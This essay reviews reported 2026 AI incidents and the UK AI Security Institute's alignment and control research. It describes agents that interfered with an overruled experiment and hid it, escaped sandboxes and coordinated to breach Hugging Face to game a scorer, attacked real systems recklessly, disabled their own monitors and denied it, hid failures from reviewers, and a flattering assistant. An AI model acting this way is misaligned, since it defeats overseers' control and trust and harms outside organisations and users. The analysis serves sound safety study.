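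Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures and found some. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and its team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, though several often blocked or altered the experiment openly. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so its behavior in a real laboratory is hard to predict.

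A security team could log all of these interventions as unauthorised changes. Lynch and colleagues also want to know whether an agent made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict and went ahead anyway, because the two call for different safeguards. That question was the hardest to answer about the real incidents.

### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each task required an agent to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

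METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on containing untrustworthy AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

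The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had found a way to cheat that gave them the right answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers and would disqualify them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

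Hugging Face could easily identify its adversary. Intruders had entered its systems and taken some private data, and it could lock them out without knowing their motives. OpenAI's position was stranger because the intruders were its own agents, which showed no sign of aiming to hurt anyone. The agents did a good deal of research into falsifying the records of their own actions, but they did it to deceive the scorer. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

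Some agents recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might still serve the goal. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused because it judged that its instructions did not cover harming real systems, then continued after a second agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. This resembles the case of the planted web page, except that the unauthorised instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents.

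Agents had been using an earlier message board during training since May, and at the start of July, just before the attack, their activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. OpenAI then restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new board and found another way onto the internet, and within three days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

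The security team had made sensible repairs, but the agents were still trying to pass impossible tasks. Likewise, changing permissions in the database example would not remove the learned aim. The people handling the July incident didn't understand what was happening. Another team had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for the response had not learned why those signs mattered.

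OpenAI's explanation begins with a training run that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which it had allowed agents to work together. Once the agents were in contact, they adopted one another's goals.

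But OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the protections it gives its customers. When it later tested the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, and the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

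The evidence has limits. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of their work and could redact what they published, although they wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They looked almost entirely at one week in July and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. The account of what went wrong in training comes from OpenAI alone.

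### An open network and a model willing to go on

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and on 30 July reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

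Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them security companies' scanners, and the model got into one company's live database. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it realised the accounts were real. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional company. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

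It is hard to say which rule the models broke, because their instructions never listed the systems they could attack. Opus 4.7 therefore disobeyed no written order, but it ignored a rule any professional tester would take for granted, which is not to attack a real company without its permission. A security policy can state that rule, but the people who wrote this one saw no need to because they thought the network was closed.

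In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had kept saying that their targets were simulated. It admitted in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this could do harm.

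The best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic took the results the model had received from the systems it was using and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then edited the record to make the target look more real and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. It gave up its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the action, and 40% of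 the time when given three steps earlier.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from a mistake by whether the model knows it is causing harm, and it is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew. The model could recognise the evidence when it saw each piece separately, but Anthropic found no sign that it was aware of misleading anyone. A security team can close the network without answering this question, but an alignment team needs the answer to choose a fix, because a misinformed model needs clearer instructions, while one that discounts what it sees needs different training. Anthropic was also judging its own models, using edited reruns that could not fully reproduce the original conditions. It has since asked METR to investigate independently.

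TechSpot quotes Anthropic as blaming a "failure of operational security" while also conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned". Both were necessary. The chance of such an incident in any one test is

P(open network) × P(model goes on, given an open network)

and if either factor is zero, nothing happens. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The research model shows the other way out, since it stopped once it understood where it was, though in most reruns it carried on.

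By a rough calculation, better isolation prevents far more incidents in a laboratory than better-behaved models do. When Anthropic simulated a similar misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. If one test environment in 100 were accidentally open, 1,000 tests would lead to an expected eight incidents with the older model and three with the newer ones. If engineers cut the misconfigurations to one in 10,000, the expected number would fall to 0.08 even with the older model.

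That advantage disappears once an agent needs the internet to do its job. The first factor is then 1, and a great deal depends on how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions such a case, which AISI had reported on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

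Monitoring can help, but a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to the same false conclusion, that everything was simulated.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

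On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases that look even more like the work of an insider. According to AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on 3 October while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat application, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts as well. In the second case, which came to light three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so.

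Nobody had attacked OpenAI in either case, and the agents' assignments were routine. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The first case therefore looks much like the manager's vague instruction. The false denial in the second is harder to explain as a misreading, though an agent can also misstate its own work by mistake.

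OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. A security engineer would remove the agents' permission to alter their own monitors, which would be worth doing under either explanation. But if the agents do tend to evade monitoring, they may find another way to do so, and OpenAI would have less reason to trust the records its monitors had already produced.

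### Two lists of repairs

OpenAI listed its security measures and its alignment measures separately after the Hugging Face attack. The same division works for the other cases:

| Case | Rule broken | Security repair | Alignment repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stay isolated from other agents and from outside systems | Stronger isolation, monitoring of every test, faster escalation of warnings | Reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible; teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions |
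| Anthropic's four incidents | Do not attack real organisations, a rule the instructions left unstated | Checks on the network and on outside partners, live monitors | Train models not to be reckless or to discount evidence that a target is real |
| OpenAI's monitoring cases | Leave safeguards in place | No permission to change monitors | Find out why the agents did it; train them to ask first and to report truthfully |

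If AI safety and cybersecurity were the same problem, we would expect a fix for one to go a long way toward fixing the other. That mostly did not happen. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the compromised service in July, and the agents attacked again within days. Anthropic's newer models behaved better, but they still misbehaved often enough that accidentally connecting them to the internet during a hacking test would be unsafe.

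A defender of the identity claim could answer that security has always dealt with the causes of attacks as well as the defenses against them. Companies that worry about insiders look at pay, grievances and incentives, and a badly designed scoring rule is an incentive too. This is a fair description of good security management. But if "security" also covers the design of an AI system's aims, the identity claim is true only under a broader definition of the word, and it no longer helps engineers predict which methods will work.

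### Whether Christiano was right

Christiano had predicted that control problems would appear first as security problems, and the events of summer 2026 at first sight seemed to prove him right. The most serious known failures of control were cyber-attacks, and OpenAI discovered what its agents had been doing because of an ordinary security alert about suspicious credentials. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar wrote that the Hugging Face attack was more about containment than about the attacker, and argued that 30-year-old security principles still decided the outcome. He was writing for Sophos, which sells security products, but Anthropic supported his argument when it said that isolation would have prevented its own incidents.

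But the prediction came true for a different reason than Christiano gave. He expected outsiders to search for inputs that would make a system misbehave, while in these cases the agents did the searching because they were trying to complete a task. These cases fit Yudkowsky's version better, since he had argued that a strong enough search for high scores can have the same effect as an adversary, even when there isn't one.

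The incidents also looked like cyber-attacks partly because the developers had told these models to hack and had removed the usual safeguards, so a reckless model was likely to produce a hacking incident. The same faults take other forms in other work. Anthropic had earlier seen Claude Fable 5 talk itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. The problem also predates the break-ins. About ten years earlier, in a well-known case that OpenAI compares to its agents' cheating, an AI system playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race, and nobody thought of that as a security problem.

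The evidence favours the other reading, that security describes the damage without explaining its cause. Terms such as "intruder" and "compromised credentials" accurately describe what happened to Hugging Face and help identify useful repairs, but they do not explain why 700 agents went to such lengths to understand a scorer. The incidents still support the narrower claim, which even Pope accepted, that containing a capable system with an unwanted aim is a security problem. They also suggest that the aim need not be hostile or even unusual, since these agents were trying to pass a test and were dangerous because of what they were prepared to do to pass it.

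### The state sues the company

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public, engaging in unfair and unlawful business practices, and creating a "public nuisance" by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then obstructed his investigation.

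In this account the agents are a hazard rather than attackers or insiders, and the company is responsible for them much as a factory is responsible for its smoke. The state can allege both a security failure and an alignment failure, and its complaint does. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices, and that it also accuses OpenAI of building models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors.

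The choice matters more to the defence. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and spoke of "misaligned model activity". OpenAI looks less negligent if the cause was an unsolved, industry-wide research problem than if it failed to use precautions it already had. But OpenAI wrote in its August report that it had monitors for this kind of behaviour and had not switched them on for these tests, which gives the state some help on that point.

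## February 2025 to November 2026: alignment inside an institute named for security

California and OpenAI disagree about who should have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, though neither defends it. Security work usually starts with that kind of question. Security engineers take the limits on a system's behavior as given and ask whether it will keep to them when somebody tries to push it past them. Alignment researchers need to know that too, but they also have to ask what the limits should be, whether anyone can write them down, and whether the system's own aims fit them.

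The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planning committee included Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, treats specification, verification and monitoring as separate tasks. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems starts with specification and validation, which define the system's purpose, and later covers verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Monitoring is in another chapter, on control. Security engineers can contribute a lot to verification and control, but they are not trained to define what a system is for.

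### An assistant that flatters

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that comments on business plans. Users rate each answer from 0 to 1, and the developer trains the assistant to earn higher ratings. On average, people with good plans rate honest praise 0.9, while people with bad plans rate honest criticism 0.6 and praise 0.8. If half the plans are bad, an honest assistant averages 0.75 and one that praises every plan averages 0.85, so training favours flattery.

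The praise is now useless as advice, because good and bad plans get the same praise. Some users will put their savings into businesses that an honest assistant would have warned them about. Yet nobody has attacked the assistant. It reads only the plans users give it, leaks nothing and obeys every access rule. Lin and colleagues would find no adversary here, because the users whose ratings caused the problem are also the ones it harms.

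The company could have forbidden its agent from deleting customer records with a one-line rule. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) treats controlling an AI system's motivations and controlling its options as separate tasks. Restricting options does little to prevent flattery, because a system can flatter customers using only its ability to answer them, which is the service they pay for.

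### Widening the policy

One can reply that a security policy contains whatever its owners put into it. The company could add a rule that the assistant must not praise a plan more than it deserves, and the security team could then look for flattery as it would for any other violation. Financial firms already have similar rules about the advice their human staff may give.

The reply is logically correct, but the wider rule is hard to write because somebody has to decide how much praise a plan deserves. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who advises the AI Security Institute on its alignment grants, says that alignment's general goals "may be simple to state" but need a great deal of research to make them concrete. The institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* treats turning such goals into measurable tasks as a research area in its own right, partly because human judges often lack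 the expertise, money or time to assess an answer. If an expert has to read every business plan to check the assistant's verdict, the company could sell the expert's opinion instead.

The rule is also hard to enforce. A monitor can catch a forbidden deletion as it happens, but it can't tell from one conversation whether "this is a strong plan" is flattery, because that depends on whether the assistant would have said the same about a weak plan. Testers have to compare conversations. They could submit the same plan as the user's own work and then as a rival's, to see whether the verdict changes. That would expose an assistant that favours whoever is asking, but to expose one that praises everybody, they would need plans they already knew were bad.

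Suppose the developer instead adds an AI judge that subtracts 1 from the assistant's score whenever it detects undeserved praise. If the judge detects a fraction d of such praise, praising a bad plan scores 0.8 − d on average, while honest criticism still scores 0.6. Honest criticism therefore scores higher once d exceeds 20%. But d will probably fall during training, because the assistant will learn to give the kinds of undeserved praise that the judge tends to miss. FAR AI warned of this problem with helper models in general.

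A stricter judge sometimes punishes praise that a good plan deserved. If it does so a fraction f of the time, honest praise earns 0.9 − f. If authors of good plans also give criticism 0.6, then once f exceeds 30%, the assistant earns more by finding fault with good plans, and the developer has replaced an assistant that flatters with one that criticizes unfairly.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, propose an easier way to widen the rules. They think hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, so they want legislation and company monitoring to govern how people use AI systems and what happens as a result. They draw on building DBOT, a system that imitates the stock-valuation expert Aswath Damodaran. DBOT divides the work among agents with simple tasks, such as turning a company's expected growth, margins and cost of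 capital into a price per share.

A person can check a calculation like that, so a rule about it is easy to write and enforce. The company in the example could likewise limit its assistant to projecting cash flow and comparing the plan with similar businesses, and forbid it from giving an overall opinion. That would prevent much of the flattery, but it would remove the feature many customers wanted most. Dhar and Sedoc also aim to prevent "foreseeable harms", and people can only write such rules for harms they have thought of.

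A policy can therefore cover a good deal of alignment if people keep extending it, but security engineers' expertise helps less as the policy comes to depend on judgements such as whether a business plan deserved its praise. Two engineers can usually agree on whether somebody broke an access rule, and they are much less likely to agree on whether praise was deserved.

### What the renaming left out

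The same distinction helps make sense of the two subjects, bias and freedom of speech, that the UK government ruled out when it renamed AISI. Both involve disputes about what the policy should be. Nobody can test whether a recruitment system discriminates without first deciding which differences in treatment are unfair.

The press release did not mention other concerns, including misalignment and loss of control. Readers can compare the announcement with the work that followed by consulting the institute's research agenda, which the trade association techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025.

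| Concern | Press release, February 2025 | AISI's published work since then |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Excluded | No programme in the research agenda |
| Freedom of speech | Excluded | No programme in the research agenda |
| Misalignment | Not mentioned | An alignment team and a £27 million grant fund |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Teams for control and for autonomous systems |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Not mentioned | A human influence team |
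| Over-reliance and accidents in important services | Not mentioned | A societal resilience team |

The government kept its word that the institute would not focus on bias. The closest the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our Research Agenda* comes to the subject is a game in which a player questions a person or an AI system in a chat and tries to work out whether the answers are true. The researchers hope to learn, among other things, whether some groups of people are easier for AI to deceive, but this would not show whether a system treats those groups unfairly. AISI adds that it can't publish all its research objectives because some of the work is sensitive, but the unpublished work is more likely to be about weapons than discrimination.

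The AI Security Institute kept working on several of the unmentioned concerns. Its human influence team studies emotional bonds between people and chatbots, and influence too subtle for users to notice. The team planned to test whether people who ask AI models for advice about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, which is the closest AISI's agenda comes to the flattering assistant. AISI has since published a large study in the journal *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

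The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, so AISI added it around the time of the renaming. The subjects include people relying too heavily on AI, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact, none of which requires an attacker. AISI later described the team's job as monitoring how people use advanced AI in different settings and giving the government evidence about the risks. The team covers some of the accidents that the Center for AI Policy feared the renamed institute would neglect, though monitoring alone can't make anyone prevent them.

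### Containing a system and changing its aims

About a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute was recruiting for control and alignment teams "to counter loss of control". Their division of labour follows Carlsmith's distinction fairly closely. The control team tries to limit the harm a misaligned system can do, and the alignment team looks for ways to build systems that don't try to cause harm.

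Control research is recognisably security work. The team builds copies of the computer systems that AI companies use and gives an agent a legitimate task there along with a hidden harmful one, such as stealing the model's weights or other secrets, running an unauthorised copy of the model, or sabotaging safety research. The researchers then test whether their monitoring and access limits stop the agent from completing the harmful task. They also want to learn which lessons from defending systems against people apply to AI agents.

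AISI sketched a safety case to show how a company might use such tests to argue that an agent will not leak sensitive information. The argument depends on three claims:

1. The red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
2. The controls work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests.
3. The developer is cautious when it estimates the risk in real use from the test results.

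The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true. Even then, the argument covers only real use, and in July 2026 the danger came from tests, which OpenAI ran without many of the protections it gives its customers.

The autonomous systems team also borrows safety engineering methods from aviation and nuclear power, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The agenda also includes plans to study when restrictions on communication between AI agents might fail, because agents that could communicate might coordinate an attack. AISI's researchers identified this danger without an outside attacker revealing it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents got round that kind of restriction and attacked Hugging Face together.

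The alignment team assumes that such containment will eventually fail. In a post about the agenda, its members in the AI Security Institute wrote that no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI. They focus on honesty because a dishonest system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. Honest systems could also help with the rest of alignment research without raising fears of sabotage, although, according to the agenda, an AI researcher could be "honest but wrong".

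One method they are developing is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, proposed with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person judges which is right. The hope is that a judge who could not find a mistake in a long technical argument on their own can recognise it once an opponent points it out. Training would then reward true answers even on subjects the judge does not fully understand.

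The team wants to support this with an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged (further training would barely change it). The proof does not show that training will converge, so the team needs separate evidence for that. It also needs experiments to check whether the theory describes real models and real human judges, who make mistakes.

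This approach has known obstacles. A dishonest debater may be able to quickly write a convoluted argument whose flaw takes its honest opponent exponentially longer to find. If the search time doubled with each step added to the argument, 40 added steps would make the search about a trillion times as long. Training may also fail to converge because the model never tries the behaviour that would score best. Even a method that keeps a system honest on average allows occasional dishonest answers, and in some settings one is enough to cause a disaster.

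In a debate about the business plans, a second AI system would point out each plan's weaknesses before the user rated the praise. Training would then reward something closer to good advice, without the developer needing a rule to define flattery. This should help users who want the truth but can't see it for themselves. It would do less for users who would rather not hear it, because they could read the objections and still rate the praise 0.8.

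### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays other people to do this research. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million and partners including Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, computing credits from Amazon and introductions to private investors.

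In that press release, Kyle said that alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". When he renamed the institute five months earlier, its chair had said that it had focused on security from the start. The two statements are consistent only if alignment is part of security. Kyle seems to have thought it was, since he talked next about protecting national security.

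AISI's fund, worth about $20 million at launch, was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The two figures are not strictly comparable because the fund did not have to spend all its money in one year.

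More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 1 in 13. By February 2026, new partners including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute had raised total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 a project. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total, saying that no single organisation could make AGI safe and that it wanted to support ideas from outside the leading companies.

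The funded work looks very little like cybersecurity. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. Their results could well apply to the flattering assistant. They also want to know whether developers can shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict which of many possible models training will produce.

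LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning, and the developers train the checker to act as little as possible on its own initiative. They hope this will reduce the risk of hidden aims. They also want the system to track the source and reliability of its information, which would also help defend against planted web pages.

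The AI Security Institute's name did affect how it described the project. Its *Our priority research areas* invites work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Researchers can ask how to stop systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Neither question covers what goals an AI system should have beyond that. A study of flattery could qualify if it shed light on deception by more powerful systems, but a study of how an assistant should treat a nervous entrepreneur probably would not.

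The funding is less secure than the research programme. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would accept new applications that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* instead said that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. One missed round doesn't show that AISI has lost interest, especially when more than 60 projects have only recently started. An alignment programme that relies partly on gifts from companies and charities may be easier to interrupt than one the Treasury pays for, and some of those companies make the models that the research is meant to improve.

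### The directors' letter

By autumn 2026, the AI Security Institute was worried that research on oversight was falling behind. In May it had published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published it the next day.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the directors' view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The directors pointed out that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and thought this was speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course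 AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a blunter passage, in which the directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This claim is about alignment and would be true even if nobody ever attacked an AI system. AISI had said much the same in its research agenda 18 months earlier.

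The newer evidence was about oversight. Faisal reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Reading this reasoning apparently made Astra a worse reviewer, much as a model's mistaken reasoning had misled some of Anthropic's monitors. Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs.

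These results make the directors' concern more concrete. If companies use AI systems to build and check other AI systems, a fault in the checker could let faults in the next model go unnoticed, even with no outsider involved. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The directors acknowledged that it is uncertain how far this will go, and in their letter they warned about where things are heading without estimating how likely a disaster is.

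### Four guardrails

Burnham read from the letter on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a transcript. Byrne, one of the MPs, had asked both how the country would defend itself against AI-enabled attacks and what Burnham would do about AI systems that advance faster than anyone can keep them safe. Burnham answered that humans had to remain in control, and proposed what the Prime Minister's Office called four guardrails for an international agreement:

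- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies.
- **AI for good.** The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

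Only the last few words are about people who mean harm. The first guardrail begins with a fair definition of alignment and then covers control, meaning the ability to correct a system that is already running. The other two would apply equally to a stolen model and a misaligned one. A prime minister advised by a security institute had therefore proposed a programme mostly about safety.

Burnham also used the word "safety". In his published statement, he said he hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on "AI safety" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries to help ensure "the safety of frontier AI models". At the hearing, he credited Rishi Sunak with establishing the AI Security Institute, although Sunak had called it the AI Safety Institute and had left office before the name changed. Burnham seems to have attached little importance to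 the difference between the two words.

Kyle's renaming of AISI broadly left its work on misalignment unchanged. Its founding paper had included loss of control in 2023, it recruited alignment researchers within weeks of becoming a security institute, and it was still writing about "safety techniques" in its letter to Burnham. The change did affect work on bias, which the government excluded and AISI has not taken up again.

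Ministers may also have listened to AISI's warnings about alignment because they came from a security body. Burnham discussed the letter in the same session as a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. At such a time, an institute with close links to the intelligence services could expect ministers to listen. If AISI had been known mainly for its work on fairness, a prime minister preoccupied with attacks might have left its letter to a junior minister.

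But Burnham gave other reasons for speaking out. He said people in the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed, and he had also talked to other national leaders. Byrne adds that MPs had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier with many of the same principles. After a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers, a letter from an AI *Safety* Institute would very likely have reached the prime minister too. The available evidence can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of those events.

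The name may have had more influence on which parts of alignment ministers heard about. AISI presented misalignment as a danger to collective security, and that version reached the G20 agenda. Both AISI and Burnham have given much less attention to what AI systems should want when nobody's security is at stake. AISI might have made the same choice if it had kept the word "safety" in its name, since the Bletchley summit also concentrated on misuse and loss of control.

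AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. If the standards are to test whether AI "does what we want", the people writing them will have to decide whose wants count and when to measure them. The assistant that praises every business plan does what its users want when they rate it, so it would pass a test based only on their ratings.
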